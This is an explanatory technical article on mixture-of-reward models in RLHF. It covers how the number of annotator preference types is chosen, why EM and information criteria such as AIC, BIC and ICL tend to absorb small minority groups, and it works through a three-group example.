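# Choosing the number of annotator preference types and preserving small minority clusters

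## Preference types, mixture models and the question of how many

Companies that build AI chatbots usually tune them on human judgements, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators, who may be paid raters or ordinary users, pick the better of two outputs. A second model, the reward model, learns from these picks to score outputs. Further training then pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring outputs.

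Annotators often disagree systematically. For example, some reliably want short answers, while others want detail. A developer can account for this by fitting a mixture model, which has several reward functions instead of one. A preference type is a set of annotators who are assumed to share one reward function. A component is one reward function in the fitted mixture, and K is the number of components. A person or a rule has to set K. A small group with distinct preferences may get its own component, or its members may end up in a larger group's component, which we call absorption.

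### One reward for everybody

Each record in the data holds an annotator's identity, a prompt, two responses and the annotator's choice between them. The usual link from rewards to choices is the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt $x$, responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ and a reward function $r$, the probability of choosing $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

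where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Only the gap between the two rewards matters. A gap of 0 means a coin flip, a gap of 1 means a 73 percent chance for the better response, and a gap of 2 means 88 percent. Training looks for the $r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable.

The running example is an invented dataset of 1,000 annotators who make 50 comparisons each. Group A has 600 annotators, group B has 350 and group C has 50, so group C supplies 2,500 of the 50,000 comparisons.

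Suppose that on one pair of responses 90 percent of A choose the first, against 20 percent of B and 10 percent of C. The pooled share is 61.5 percent, and a single reward model that fits it will put the two rewards 0.47 apart, a mild preference that nobody in the population holds. Removing C from the data raises the pooled share only to 64.2 percent. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that in general a single reward model is fitted to the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data.

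With more than two responses, averaging can favour a response that most annotators rank below another. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a single Bradley-Terry reward, fitted to unlimited comparisons of random pairs, ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of winning against the others. Suppose A ranks three responses P, Q, R, B ranks them Q, R, P, and C ranks them R, Q, P. Response P wins 60 percent of the time against either rival. Response Q wins 40 percent against P but 95 percent against R, for an average of 67.5. So Q ranks first, although 600 of the 1,000 annotators prefer P, and C's favourite comes last with 22.5. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this as favouring compromise responses over polarizing ones. A minority can do fairly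 well out of a compromise (C gets its second choice here), but that depends on which response is the compromise.

Training on pooled preferences can also hurt a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This harms the students who need the information much more than it helps the majority.

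Chakraborty and colleagues measured the effect by using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences. They trained one reward model on mixes from 1:1 to 10:1. Accuracy on the minority's choices fell from 70.4 to 42 percent, which is worse than guessing, while accuracy on the majority's choices rose from 66.8 to 71.6 percent. Their overall accuracy also fell, from 68.6 to 56.8 percent, but only because they gave the two groups equal weight. If the groups are weighted ten to one, as in the training data, overall accuracy is 68.9 percent, so a developer who checked only that number would have missed the minority's loss.

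Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove in *MiCRo* that when the population is a mixture of groups, the loss of any single Bradley-Terry reward, however flexible, cannot fall below a certain minimum. This minimum rises with the spread between the groups' average choice probabilities. It also scales with a lower bound on every group's share, so the result guarantees very little when one group is tiny.

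### The mixture likelihood

A mixture replaces $r$ with K reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_K$ and gives each a mixing weight $w_k$, the share of annotators that the model attributes to it. The weights add up to one. Take an annotator $i$ with $m$ comparisons who, in comparison $j$, chose $y^{+}_{ij}$ over $y^{-}_{ij}$ on prompt $x_{ij}$. The probability of all $m$ choices together is

$$L_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \prod_{j=1}^{m} \sigma\big(r_k(x_{ij}, y^{+}_{ij}) - r_k(x_{ij}, y^{-}_{ij})\big),$$

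and the log-likelihood of the dataset is the sum of $\log L_i$ over the annotators. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, build their method on this form. The product sits inside the sum because the model assumes that an annotator keeps one type through all $m$ comparisons.

That placement has a large effect. Suppose that a member of C made choices to which C's component gives probability 0.8 each and A's component gives 0.6. After one comparison, the odds still favor A by nine to one, because A has twelve times as many members. Each further comparison multiplies the odds for C by 4/3, so C becomes more likely than A at the ninth, and after 50 the odds for C are above 100,000 to one. This assumes that the mixture has a component with C's reward.

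Some methods ignore which annotator made each choice. Shen and colleagues treat every comparison as a separate draw from the mixture and let the weights depend on the prompt. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to rankings of several responses, but with constant weights and the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry beyond pairs. These methods suit public datasets without annotator identities, but they have an identifiability problem, meaning that two different mixtures can generate exactly the same data.

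Chidambaram and colleagues give a short proof that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population with opposing preferences from an indifferent one, however many people take part. If half the population has some linear reward and the other half has its exact negative, every pair of responses splits 50/50, just as it would if nobody had a preference. Li and colleagues adapt a more general result, that a mixture of K Plackett-Luce models is unidentifiable from rankings of 2K − 1 responses or fewer, so pairwise comparisons are insufficient even for K = 2. In their synthetic experiment, mixtures fitted to pairs did no better than random guessing at recovering three or four clusters.

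Repeated choices by the same person help, because someone who picked the longer answer 45 times out of 50 is plainly not indifferent to length. Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied comparisons determine one person's linear reward, although the number needed grows with the number of reward parameters. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that with two or more user types, no method can learn the ranking of responses by average reward from pairwise choices without information about the annotators. A dataset that doesn't record who made each choice therefore lacks much of the information needed to fit a mixture model.

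Expectation-maximization (EM) fits the mixture without knowing in advance which annotators belong to which component. It alternates between two steps. The E-step computes the probability that each annotator belongs to each component, called the responsibility, by dividing component $k$'s term in the sum above by $L_i$. The M-step sets each mixing weight to the average responsibility for that component and refits each reward function on everyone's comparisons, weighted by each annotator's responsibility. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) describes the same scheme for mixtures in general. Chakraborty and colleagues use a hard-assignment variant, which places each annotator entirely in the component that best fits their choices. The result depends on the starting point, and a bad start is one reason EM can absorb a small group into a larger one.

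### Four ways to preserve group C

The claim that a method "preserves" group C can mean any of the following:

- A component exists for C, so that one of the K fitted reward functions resembles C's reward more than A's or B's.
- C's members go to that component, with high responsibilities for most of the 50.
- The component estimates C's reward well, and so predicts what C's members would choose on new pairs.
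- The final chatbot serves C, in that its answers suit C's members.

One of these can hold when another does not. A component for C can contain only 20 of C's 50 members, along with some members of B. All 50 can be assigned correctly and still supply too few comparisons to train a large reward model. The reward for C can be excellent but have no effect on the last stage of training. And a chatbot can serve C without a component for C, on prompts where C has the same preferences as A.

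Training a single chatbot from the fitted components requires a separate rule. Chakraborty and colleagues train the chatbot for whichever group currently fares worst. Chidambaram and colleagues minimize the largest regret, where a group's regret is how much worse the chatbot serves it than the model that would suit it best. In both cases the "groups" are the fitted components. If C has no component, a rule meant to protect the worst-off group will therefore compare only A and B.

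Evidence in this field often bears on only one of the four senses. Chakraborty and colleagues report that EM placed every user in the correct cluster after four rounds, which is a result about assignment. The training data held 30 users from each of two groups, so the result doesn't show how well EM handles small groups. Their results for the final chatbot come from a separate test, in which GPT-4 compared its answers to 50 prompts with those of the untuned model. In one of the three datasets, the second group's win rate was 60 percent with their method and 52 percent with a single reward trained on equal groups, a difference of about four prompts.

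Chidambaram and colleagues score their mixture differently. For each planted group (a preference type built into the data so that its recovery can be checked), they take whichever of the K fitted models does best on that group's test data. This is a reasonable measure of whether at least one model suits the group, but it does not show which models the group's members were assigned to, and one model may be the best match for two groups.

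Shen and colleagues fitted ten components to data labelled on nine qualities, such as clarity and humor. Four of the components were enough to reach the top accuracy on all nine. They suggest that correlated qualities may explain the overlap, which is plausible. Still, the number of components that do well is a poor guide to the number of distinct preferences in the data.

### Who sets K

Published methods mostly take K as given or treat it as a tuning setting. The algorithm of Chakraborty and colleagues requires the number of clusters as an input, and in their larger experiments they set it to two, the number of groups they had built in. In August 2026, Li and colleagues still called it a hyperparameter, which the developer picks before fitting the model.

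Chidambaram and colleagues tried several values of K on validation data from each planted group and chose K = 4 for both of their datasets. Four was the planted number in one dataset, which simulated respondents from four countries, but the other had three planted personalities. Accuracy showed no trend as K changed, so they used reward margins, the average gap between the rewards of chosen and rejected responses. These peaked at four or rose only slightly beyond it, whichever group's data they used. With real annotators, a developer could not draw validation data from every group, because the groups are what the method is supposed to find. Memory use is also a reason to keep K small, since it grows in proportion to K when each component is a tuned language model, as in their method.

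Shen and colleagues found that too small a K hurts and that too large a K is "relatively benign", since redundant components tend to get low weights. This is limited support for choosing a large K to preserve a small group, because they judged each K by the accuracy of the best component for each quality, a measure that spare components can hardly lower. They also report that with a larger K, the second stage of their method, which learns which components to use for a given request, was harder to train and needed more labelled examples.

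There may be no correct number of preference types. Chidambaram and colleagues concede that real preferences most likely lie on a continuum, but defend discrete types as a standard approximation that is easier to interpret and to estimate from limited data. A cluster that predicts choices well may still not match any group that people would recognize. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these clusters may predict behavior better than demographic labels do, but are harder to interpret socially.

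*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes an alternative without preference types, called low-rank reward modeling. It learns K basic reward functions and gives each annotator a personal set of weights on them. Annotators aren't sorted into groups, so none can be put in the wrong one. But the developer still has to choose K, and the method loses any preference that none of the K functions can express.

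Statisticians can choose the number of types, K, more formally by comparing values of K on held-out likelihood, the probability that the fitted model gives to data kept out of training, or on AIC and BIC, which penalize each extra parameter. They can also use a Dirichlet process, a prior that leaves the number of occupied components open. All of these methods use the likelihood of everyone's choices combined, and in the running example 95 percent of those choices come from A and B.

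## Why a fitted mixture absorbs small groups

Setting K high enough for group C doesn't ensure that a component will fit it. The data may contain too little information to distinguish C's members from everyone else, or EM may place them in B's component even though the data would support a better fit. If K is too low, the fit merges the groups whose merger reduces the likelihood least, and these usually include a small group. All of these problems arise with K fixed in advance.

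### What the choices can reveal

The hardest case is a dataset with one comparison per annotator, where two equal and opposite camps look just like an indifferent population. The proof by Chidambaram and colleagues uses a linear reward, $r(x,y) = \beta^\top \psi(x,y)$, where $\psi$ lists features of a response, such as its relevance or style, and $\beta$ lists how much a person cares about each.

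Suppose that half the annotators have preferences $\beta$ and the other half have $-\beta$. Write $d$ for the difference in features between two responses. The share of annotators who choose the first response is

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(\beta^\top d) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-\beta^\top d) = \tfrac12\,\sigma(\beta^\top d) + \tfrac12\big(1 - \sigma(\beta^\top d)\big) = \tfrac12 .$$

This holds for every pair of responses and every $\beta$, so it makes no difference how strongly the two halves feel.

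The same cancellation can happen inside a larger population. If C's 50 members have preferences $\beta$ and 50 other annotators have $-\beta$, then one choice from each of these 100 annotators looks exactly like one choice from each of 100 annotators with no preference.

Exact opposites in equal numbers are a special case, though. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that anonymous pairwise comparisons of five or more items determine a mixture of two Bradley-Terry components for almost all parameter values. The population with $\beta$ and $-\beta$ is one of the exceptions, which a random draw of the parameters would have zero probability of hitting.

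The theorem does not establish that C can be recovered from real data. It covers only two components, while the example has three groups, and it assumes that the analyst knows every choice probability exactly. With real data, parameters close to an exception are nearly as hard to recover as the exception itself. A small group's parameters are always close to an exception, because a component with a mixing weight of zero has no effect on the data, whatever its reward. In the earlier example, C's presence moved the pooled share on one pair from 64.2 to 61.5 percent. It takes about 320 answers to that pair for the standard error to be as small as this shift.

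Asking annotators to pick the best of three responses removes the cancellation. Suppose half the annotators give three responses the rewards 1, 0 and −1, and the other half give them −1, 0 and 1. The first half choose the responses 67, 24 and 9 percent of the time, and the second half do the reverse. Together they choose them 38, 24 and 38 percent of the time, whereas indifferent annotators would choose each a third of the time. The middle response loses votes because it is neither group's favorite, which a pairwise comparison can't show.

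Chidambaram and colleagues take the general conditions from a theorem that the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues published in 2012. With unlimited annotators, one choice each is enough to determine the whole distribution of $\beta$ if:

- each choice is between at least three responses;
- the features of the responses vary freely over some region around zero;
- a person's $\beta$ is independent of the prompts and responses that the person sees;
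- the moments of the distribution of $\beta$ don't grow too fast, which is always true with a finite number of types.

The third condition is reasonable for paid raters who receive prompts at random, but doubtful for ordinary users, whose preferences may influence the prompts they write.

Full rankings are more informative than a single favorite. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) proves that rankings of four or more items identify a mixture of two components. For larger mixtures, *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* reports that rankings of $n \ge 6$ items are sufficient to identify up to $\lfloor (n-2)/2 \rfloor!$ components for almost all parameter values. Under this condition, three components require rankings of at least eight items, and few annotators would carefully rank eight long answers.

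The other solution is to collect many pairwise comparisons from each person. For one annotator, the log-odds of each choice equal $\beta^\top d$, so every comparison gives one linear equation in $\beta$. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that these equations have a unique solution if the feature differences $d$ span all the dimensions of $\beta$. But the log-odds come from choice probabilities, and a single choice is only noisy evidence of a probability. A realistic reward model also has an enormous number of parameters.

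A mixture needs less than this, because it pools the comparisons of everyone in a component. Even two comparisons per person give some information about how preferences differ. Suppose half the annotators choose a response with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. If each annotator judges the pair twice, independently, they will repeat their choice 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for indifferent annotators. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses this kind of agreement to estimate how much the reward gap between two responses varies across people. It also proves that no method can estimate this variance consistently by minimizing an average loss over anonymous records. But the variance measures only how much people disagree, so it can be the same for two equal camps as for a population with a small, extreme minority.

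Recovering the groups themselves takes far more data. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, analyze a method for $n$ annotators in $g$ groups who all compare items from one fixed set of $q$. The method first summarizes each annotator by a net-win vector, which records for every item how often it won minus how often it lost. Spectral clustering then keeps only the $g$ strongest directions of variation in these vectors and groups annotators who lie close together. Finally, the method fits one Bradley-Terry model to each cluster. The clustering is accurate for most annotators when each group supplies a number of comparisons on the order of

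$$g \cdot \max(q, n) \cdot \ln q \cdot (\ln n)^2 .$$

For three groups, 1,000 annotators and 100 items, this is about 660,000 comparisons per group, even without the theorem's large constant factor. Group C has 2,500. The bound is a sufficient condition that describes how the requirement grows, so clustering could still work on the running example, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Wu and colleagues also assume that all groups are the same size, which rules out a small group. Their theorem allows a fraction $1/\ln n$ of each group to end up in the wrong cluster. With three groups of 333, that is 48 people per group. This error is tolerable in groups that large, but 48 errors would be enough to misplace every member of C.

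Two features of the algorithm could make it miss C. First, the strength of a group's direction of variation grows with the square root of the group's size. With 50 members, C would have a direction about 2.6 times weaker than that of an equally distinctive group of 333, and it could fall below the noise. Second, the algorithm builds each cluster around an annotator picked at random from those still unassigned. If the first two clusters capture 90 percent of A and B and nobody from C, the remaining pool has 95 members of A and B and all 50 of C, so the third cluster has only about a one in three chance of starting from a member of C.

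### How much evidence a small group needs

Suppose now that the mixture already has a component with exactly C's reward. EM still has to assign C's members to it. A responsibility is proportional to the component's mixing weight times the probability that the component gives to the annotator's choices. For the comparison between C and B, taking logarithms gives

$$\ln \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_B} = \ln \frac{w_C}{w_B} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \ln \frac{p_C(j)}{p_B(j)},$$

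where $\gamma$ is a responsibility and $p_C(j)$ is the probability that C's component gives to the annotator's choice in comparison $j$. The sum is the evidence from the choices. Its unit is the nat, the unit of log-likelihood when logarithms are natural.

The first term is $\ln(50/350) = -1.95$. A member of C therefore needs 1.95 nats of evidence before C's component becomes more likely than B's, or about 10 comparisons at 0.2 nats each. The threshold against A is $\ln 12$, or 2.48 nats.

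An average of 0.2 nats per comparison is a fairly clear difference in preferences. A comparison yields about that much (0.19) if C's members choose one response 80 percent of the time while B's members split evenly. Even so, 10 comparisons only bring the average member of C to the threshold. Some members will reach it sooner by luck, and others will still look like members of B after 10.

The table below shows this calculation for B and C alone, assuming both components already have the right rewards. Each annotator is assigned entirely to the component with the higher responsibility. The rows without mixing weights use only the likelihood of the choices, as Chakraborty and colleagues do.

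| Comparisons per annotator | Mixing weights | Members of C in C's component (of 50) | Members of B in C's component (of 350) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | used | 19 | 4 |
| 10 | left out | 44 | 60 |
| 50 | used | 48 | 1 |
| 50 | left out | 49 | 3 |

With 10 comparisons, the mixing weights move most of C's members out of C's component. Leaving the weights out returns 25 of them but also adds 56 more members of B, who then outnumber C's members there. Including the weights is still correct, because B is so much larger than C that someone who chose the response eight times out of ten is about as likely to be a member of B who did so by chance as a member of C.

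With 50 comparisons the weights hardly matter, so group size alone shouldn't make the assignment step fail in the running example. However, only comparisons on which B and C differ count towards the threshold. If they differ on one topic and a fifth of the prompts touch it, only 10 of the 50 comparisons count.

Methods that treat each comparison as a separate draw from the mixture can't build up evidence in this way. A single choice in this example gives at most $\ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47$ nats in C's favor, well short of 1.95. Shen and colleagues, who use such a method, add a penalty that pulls the weights towards equality so that no component dominates. Equal weights would remove C's disadvantage, but the table shows the likely downside when the groups really are unequal.

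### Lost members and bad starts

The two steps of EM affect each other. If C's component loses members, the next M-step lowers its mixing weight. If it takes in members of B, or began from a poor guess, its reward may be a blend of the two groups' rewards. If the component gives probability 0.65 to a response that C's members choose 80 percent of the time, a comparison supplies 0.14 nats of evidence instead of 0.19. If the component's weight has also fallen to half of C's true share, with the other half going to B, the threshold rises from 1.95 to 2.7 nats. A member of C then needs about 20 comparisons instead of 10, so EM assigns more of C's members to B, and the component can weaken further.

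Whether this becomes a downward spiral depends partly on the kind of assignment. Chidambaram and colleagues use soft assignment, which divides each annotator among the components in proportion to the responsibilities. In the 10-comparison example, with the right rewards and weights, a member of C has an average responsibility of only 0.51 for C's component, and members of B supply almost half of the component's total. But the errors balance, so the total is still 50 annotators. The members of B who contribute most are those whose choices happened to resemble C's, so the refitted reward is still right on average. Soft EM can also recover from a blurred start. If C's component starts at 0.65 with the correct weight, and B's component stays fixed, one round moves C's component to 0.70.

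Hard assignment has no such balance. In the first row of the table, C's component ends up with 23 people, or 6 percent of the B and C annotators instead of 12.5 percent. Those 23 chose the response 93 percent of the time, so the refitted reward exaggerates C's preference. The component's lower weight raises the next round's threshold to 2.8 nats, but the exaggerated reward offsets the higher threshold. The assignments stop changing with 31 of C's 50 members in B's component.

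In the second row, without weights, the refitted reward gives the response a probability of 0.78, close to C's true 0.8. But most of the people in the component belong to B, so membership in it would be a poor guide to who has C's preferences.

Chidambaram and colleagues argue that soft EM has better theoretical guarantees than hard clustering. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* objects that their method adds significant complexity and lacks guarantees. Both have a point, because standard EM never lowers the likelihood from one round to the next, but it can stop at a solution that is only locally best, or at a saddle point, where a small change in the right direction would allow further improvement.

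Identical components are the simplest example of a saddle point. If B's and C's components start with the same reward, annotators' choices can't distinguish them, so every annotator has the same responsibilities. The M-step then refits both components to the same weighted data, and they stay identical. This matters in practice because the algorithm of Chidambaram and colleagues takes K copies of one language model as input. They break the tie by making the first assignments with K-means, a standard clustering method, and suggest annotators' demographics or a language model's judgements as alternatives.

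Random starts are especially likely to miss small groups. If each of three components starts from the choices of one randomly picked annotator, the chance of picking one annotator from each of A, B and C is only about 6 percent. With 10 components, the chance that at least one starts in C is still only 40 percent. A developer can run EM many times and keep the solution with the highest likelihood, which helps if the best solution has a component for C, but it may not have one when K is too small.

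### Too few components

Put the three groups on a line, with A at 0, B at 1 and C at 3, and allow only two components. The position could stand for how much a group values detail. Suppose that the fit minimizes the average squared distance between each annotator and the center of their component, as K-means does. Two of the groups have to share a center, which will lie at their weighted average. For groups with shares $w_1$ and $w_2$ at distance $d$, sharing adds an error of

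$$w_1 \left(\frac{w_2\, d}{w_1 + w_2}\right)^2 + w_2 \left(\frac{w_1\, d}{w_1 + w_2}\right)^2 = \frac{w_1 w_2}{w_1 + w_2}\, d^2 .$$

Merging A with B increases the weighted squared error by $(0.6 \times 0.35 / 0.95) \times 1 = 0.221$. Merging B with C increases it by $(0.35 \times 0.05 / 0.40) \times 4 = 0.175$, and merging A with C increases it by 0.415. The best fit therefore absorbs C into B's component, although C is twice as far from B as A is. The merged center is at 1.25, which is 0.25 from B and 1.75 from C.

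More data, more computing or better starting points would not change this result, because it is the correct solution to the stated problem. C would get its own component if it were at least 2.25 from B instead of 2, or if it had about 65 members instead of 50, with the extra 15 coming from A. When one group is much smaller than the other, merging them worsens the fit by roughly the small group's share times the squared distance between them. A group one tenth the size must therefore be about three times as far away for merging to worsen the fit by the same amount.

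Reward models are fitted by maximizing likelihood, not by minimizing squared error, but here likelihood gives even less reason to keep C separate. If the three positions are reward gaps on a single pair of responses, then under the Bradley-Terry model A, B and C choose the first response 50, 73 and 95 percent of the time. Merging A with B lowers the average log-likelihood by 0.025 nats per comparison, while merging B with C lowers it by only 0.008.

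This happens because choice probabilities level off near 0 and 1. C's preference is much stronger than B's, but a group that already chooses a response 95 percent of the time can't choose it much more often. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an extreme example with a single reward model. Nine tenths of the population slightly prefer the second of two responses, giving the first a reward of 0.5 and the second a reward of 1. The remaining tenth find the second response offensive and give it a reward of −10. About 56 percent of choices still go to the second response, so the model ranks it above the first, even though the first has the higher average reward.

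Raising K doesn't always give C its own component, because the new component may split a large group instead. Suppose that A's members also disagree about something unrelated, such as humor, and form two halves of 300 people that are 1.1 apart on this second axis. With three components, keeping A whole adds 0.18 to the error, slightly more than the 0.175 added by leaving C with B. The third component therefore goes to half of A, and C doesn't get its own until there are four. If B is also divided widely enough, C may need a fifth.

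This can happen even if the large group has no distinct halves. Suppose the opinions of A's members are normally distributed on the second axis. Splitting A down the middle then removes about 64 percent of the variance on that axis, and with a standard deviation of 0.7, this again improves the fit more than separating C. A mixture of Bradley-Terry models tends to make such splits because it gives everyone in a component the same reward, so any real variation within a type counts as misfit that a spare component can reduce.

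This also makes K-means a questionable way to choose starting points for EM. K-means favors large, spread-out groups, so EM may start with C already in B's cluster.

### How far one shared reward is from a group's own

With K = 1 every group shares one reward, and Chakraborty and colleagues give a lower bound on the resulting error for a particular group. Let $\phi^*$ be the parameters of the single reward and $\phi_u$ those of group $u$'s own reward. If $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the data, then

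$$\lVert \phi^* - \phi_u \rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon\,(1 - \eta_u)}{4D}.$$

The bound rises as the share shrinks. Here $D$ is the maximum length of a response's feature vector. The term $\varepsilon$ measures how much the group stands out. It is the distance from $u$ to some reference group $j$, minus the distance from $j$ to the farthest of the other groups. For a single pair of responses, the distance between two groups is the difference between their choice probabilities.

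The proof uses the fact that the single reward's choice probabilities are an average over the groups. If $u$ is farther from $j$ than any other group is, the average must lie some distance from $u$. Because changing the parameters by one unit changes a choice probability by at most $4D$, this difference in probabilities requires a difference in parameters. The paper's main theorem extends the same two factors, $\varepsilon$ and $1 - \eta_u$, to the final chatbot.

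The result assumes that the reward is linear in features of bounded length, that the data are unlimited, and that $\varepsilon$ is positive. It also assumes that the single reward reproduces the average choice probabilities exactly, which *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows is not always possible. Suppose half the population gives three responses rewards of 4, 2 and 0, while the other half is indifferent. The pooled choices imply a reward gap of 0.80 between the first and second responses and the same gap between the second and third, so the gap between the first and third should be 1.60. But the pooled choices imply 1.05. No single reward fits all three comparisons, so the lemma doesn't strictly apply.

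Even where it applies, the bound is loose. On the pair from the running example, A, B and C choose the first response 90, 20 and 10 percent of the time. C is 0.8 from A and B is 0.7 from A, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the bound corresponds to a gap of at least 0.095 between C and the pooled share. The actual gap is 0.515. An earlier line in the proof gives exactly this value, but the final bound is much smaller because it treats every group other than C as if it were as far from A as B is.

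The lemma also doesn't single out small groups. Chakraborty and colleagues define the minority as the group farthest from the others, whatever its size. By this definition, A is the minority on this pair because B and C are close together and A is far from both, even though A has 60 percent of the annotators. The bound for A is almost three times the bound for C.

In this example, the factor $1 - \eta_u$ correctly describes how group size affects the gap between C and the pooled share, and the effect is small. If C's share falls from 5 to 1 percent while A and B keep their relative proportions, the gap grows from 51.5 to 53.7 percentage points, but the weight of C's choices in the training loss falls by a factor of five.

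## What held-out likelihood and information criteria reward

The common scores for comparing values of K differ in how much an extra component must improve the fit. Whether a separate component for group C improves a score depends on the group's size, the number of comparisons per person and the number of parameters in a reward function.

### What each score estimates

Held-out likelihood, the fit to data kept out of training, is the most direct score for choosing the number of types. A larger mixture can always fit the training data at least as well as a smaller one, but an extra component improves the fit to new data only if it captures a pattern that recurs.

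Information criteria use all of the data for fitting and subtract a penalty instead. Let $\ell$ be the log-likelihood of the best fit, $p$ the number of free parameters, $n$ the sample size and $\gamma_{ik}$ the responsibility of component $k$ for annotator $i$. Then

$$\text{AIC} = \ell - p, \qquad \text{BIC} = \ell - \frac{p}{2}\ln n, \qquad \text{ICL} = \text{BIC} - \sum_i \sum_k \gamma_{ik} \ln \frac{1}{\gamma_{ik}},$$

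and the developer picks the K with the highest value. Textbooks often multiply these formulas by −2 and look for the lowest value, which leads to the same choice.

AIC, the Akaike information criterion, estimates the held-out log-likelihood of a new dataset of the same size. Fitting $p$ parameters raises the log-likelihood $\ell$ by about $p/2$ above its value at the true parameters, because the fit adapts to noise. The same adaptation lowers the log-likelihood of new data by about $p/2$, so AIC subtracts $p$ from $\ell$ to correct for both.

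BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, estimates the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, the likelihood averaged over all parameter values, weighted by a prior. *Estimating the Number of Components in Finite Mixture Models via Variational Approximation* (2024) explains that BIC's penalty for extra parameters comes from integrating over the parameters. With more data, fewer parameter values fit well, so a model with many parameters has a high likelihood in only a tiny part of its parameter space.

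ICL, the integrated completed likelihood, also subtracts the uncertainty about which component each annotator belongs to. This term is zero for an annotator who clearly belongs to one component and 0.69 for an annotator divided evenly between two. ICL therefore favors well-separated clusters, while BIC can be high for overlapping components if they describe the choices well.

Two other rules come from cluster analysis and use distances instead of probabilities. The elbow rule is to plot the remaining error against K and choose the K where the curve flattens. In the earlier example, A, B and C are at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and A's members also form two halves 1.1 apart in their taste for humor. The squared error falls by 0.375 with the second component, 0.18 with the third and 0.175 with the fourth. The sharpest bend is at K = 2, where C is still in B's cluster.

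The silhouette rule compares each annotator's average distance $a$ to the rest of their own cluster with their average distance $b$ to the nearest other cluster. An annotator's score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, and the developer picks the K with the highest average score. Because this rewards wide gaps, it can favor a small, distant group. If we ignore humor and assume that members of the same group are 0.5 apart, and that the distance between members of different groups equals the distance between their groups' positions, the average score is 0.49 when B and C share a cluster, 0.51 with three clusters, and 0.71 when A and B share a cluster and C has its own. K-means with K = 2 would not produce this last clustering, though, because merging B with C gives a lower squared error.

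### The worked example

Suppose A has one component, B and C share another, and the developer is considering a third for C. C's component fits its members' choices better than B's does by 0.2 nats per comparison. Over 50 comparisons, this is 10 nats per member, or 500 nats for the whole group.

Part of this gain is lost because membership in C is unobserved. The split divides the shared component's mixing weight of 0.40 into 0.35 for B and 0.05 for C. This lowers the log-likelihood by $\ln(0.40/0.35) = 0.13$ nats for each member of B and $\ln(0.40/0.05) = 2.08$ nats for each member of C. The total loss is 151 nats, which equals 400 times the entropy of a 12.5 percent share. The net gain is about 349 nats.

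If a reward function is linear in 80 features, the new component adds 80 reward parameters and one mixing weight. The penalty depends on the criterion and, for BIC, on what counts as one observation. In the last column of the table, B stays at 350 members and A's size changes to keep the total at 1,000.

| Criterion | Penalty for 81 parameters | Gain minus penalty | Own component for C? | Smallest C with its own component |
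|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 81 | 268 | yes | 15 members |
| BIC, $n$ = 1,000 annotators | 280 | 69 | yes | 42 members |
| BIC, $n$ = 50,000 comparisons | 438 | −89 | no | 62 members |

The figure of 349 nats is approximate, and its three errors can be estimated for the case where C's members choose a response 80 percent of the time and B's members split evenly. First, the shared component would move slightly from B's reward towards C's, to a choice probability of 54 percent, which lowers the gain by about 58 nats. Second, a few annotators remain hard to place even after 50 comparisons, so the loss from uncertain membership is about 7 nats smaller. Third, the new component also fits some noise, which adds about 40 nats. Together, these corrections bring the gain to about 338 nats, with a standard deviation of about 27 from chance variation in the choices. The table's conclusions don't change,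 but BIC with $n$ = 1,000 favors the split by only about two standard deviations.

More data helps C under BIC, because the gain grows in proportion to the data while the penalty grows only with its logarithm. With 2,000 annotators and the same shares, the simple calculation gives a gain of 698 nats, against a penalty of 466 even when $n$ counts comparisons. Doubling the comparisons per annotator instead raises the gain to 849 nats, because the 151-nat loss from uncertain membership stays the same.

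With only 10 comparisons per annotator, the simple calculation gives a gain of −51 nats, which is impossible because a larger mixture can't fit the training data worse. A full calculation gives about 16 nats, far below every penalty in the table. If the reward had only 10 features, C would get a component under AIC, whose penalty would be 11, but not under BIC, whose penalty would be at least 38. ICL would subtract a further 82 nats for uncertain membership, so it would reject the component even with no penalty for parameters.

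None of these criteria distinguishes a large improvement for a few people from a small improvement for many. Suppose half of A chooses a response 60 percent of the time and the other half chooses it 40 percent of the time. Giving each half its own component gains about 300 nats, roughly as much as separating C from B, although the halves differ much less than B and C do.

### Where the derivation of BIC fails

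The derivation assumes that the log-likelihood has a single, roughly quadratic peak. Suppose the population has only groups A and B, and the developer fits three components. The third can have a mixing weight of zero and any reward, or it can have B's reward and any share of B's weight. All these parameter values describe the population equally well, so the log-likelihood has a flat ridge instead of a peak.

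*A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) states the problem in terms of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves in each direction. For a three-component mixture, this matrix is singular wherever two components have the same distribution. The quadratic approximation to the log-likelihood then fails, and so does the Gaussian integral that connects BIC to the marginal likelihood. AIC's derivation needs the same approximation.

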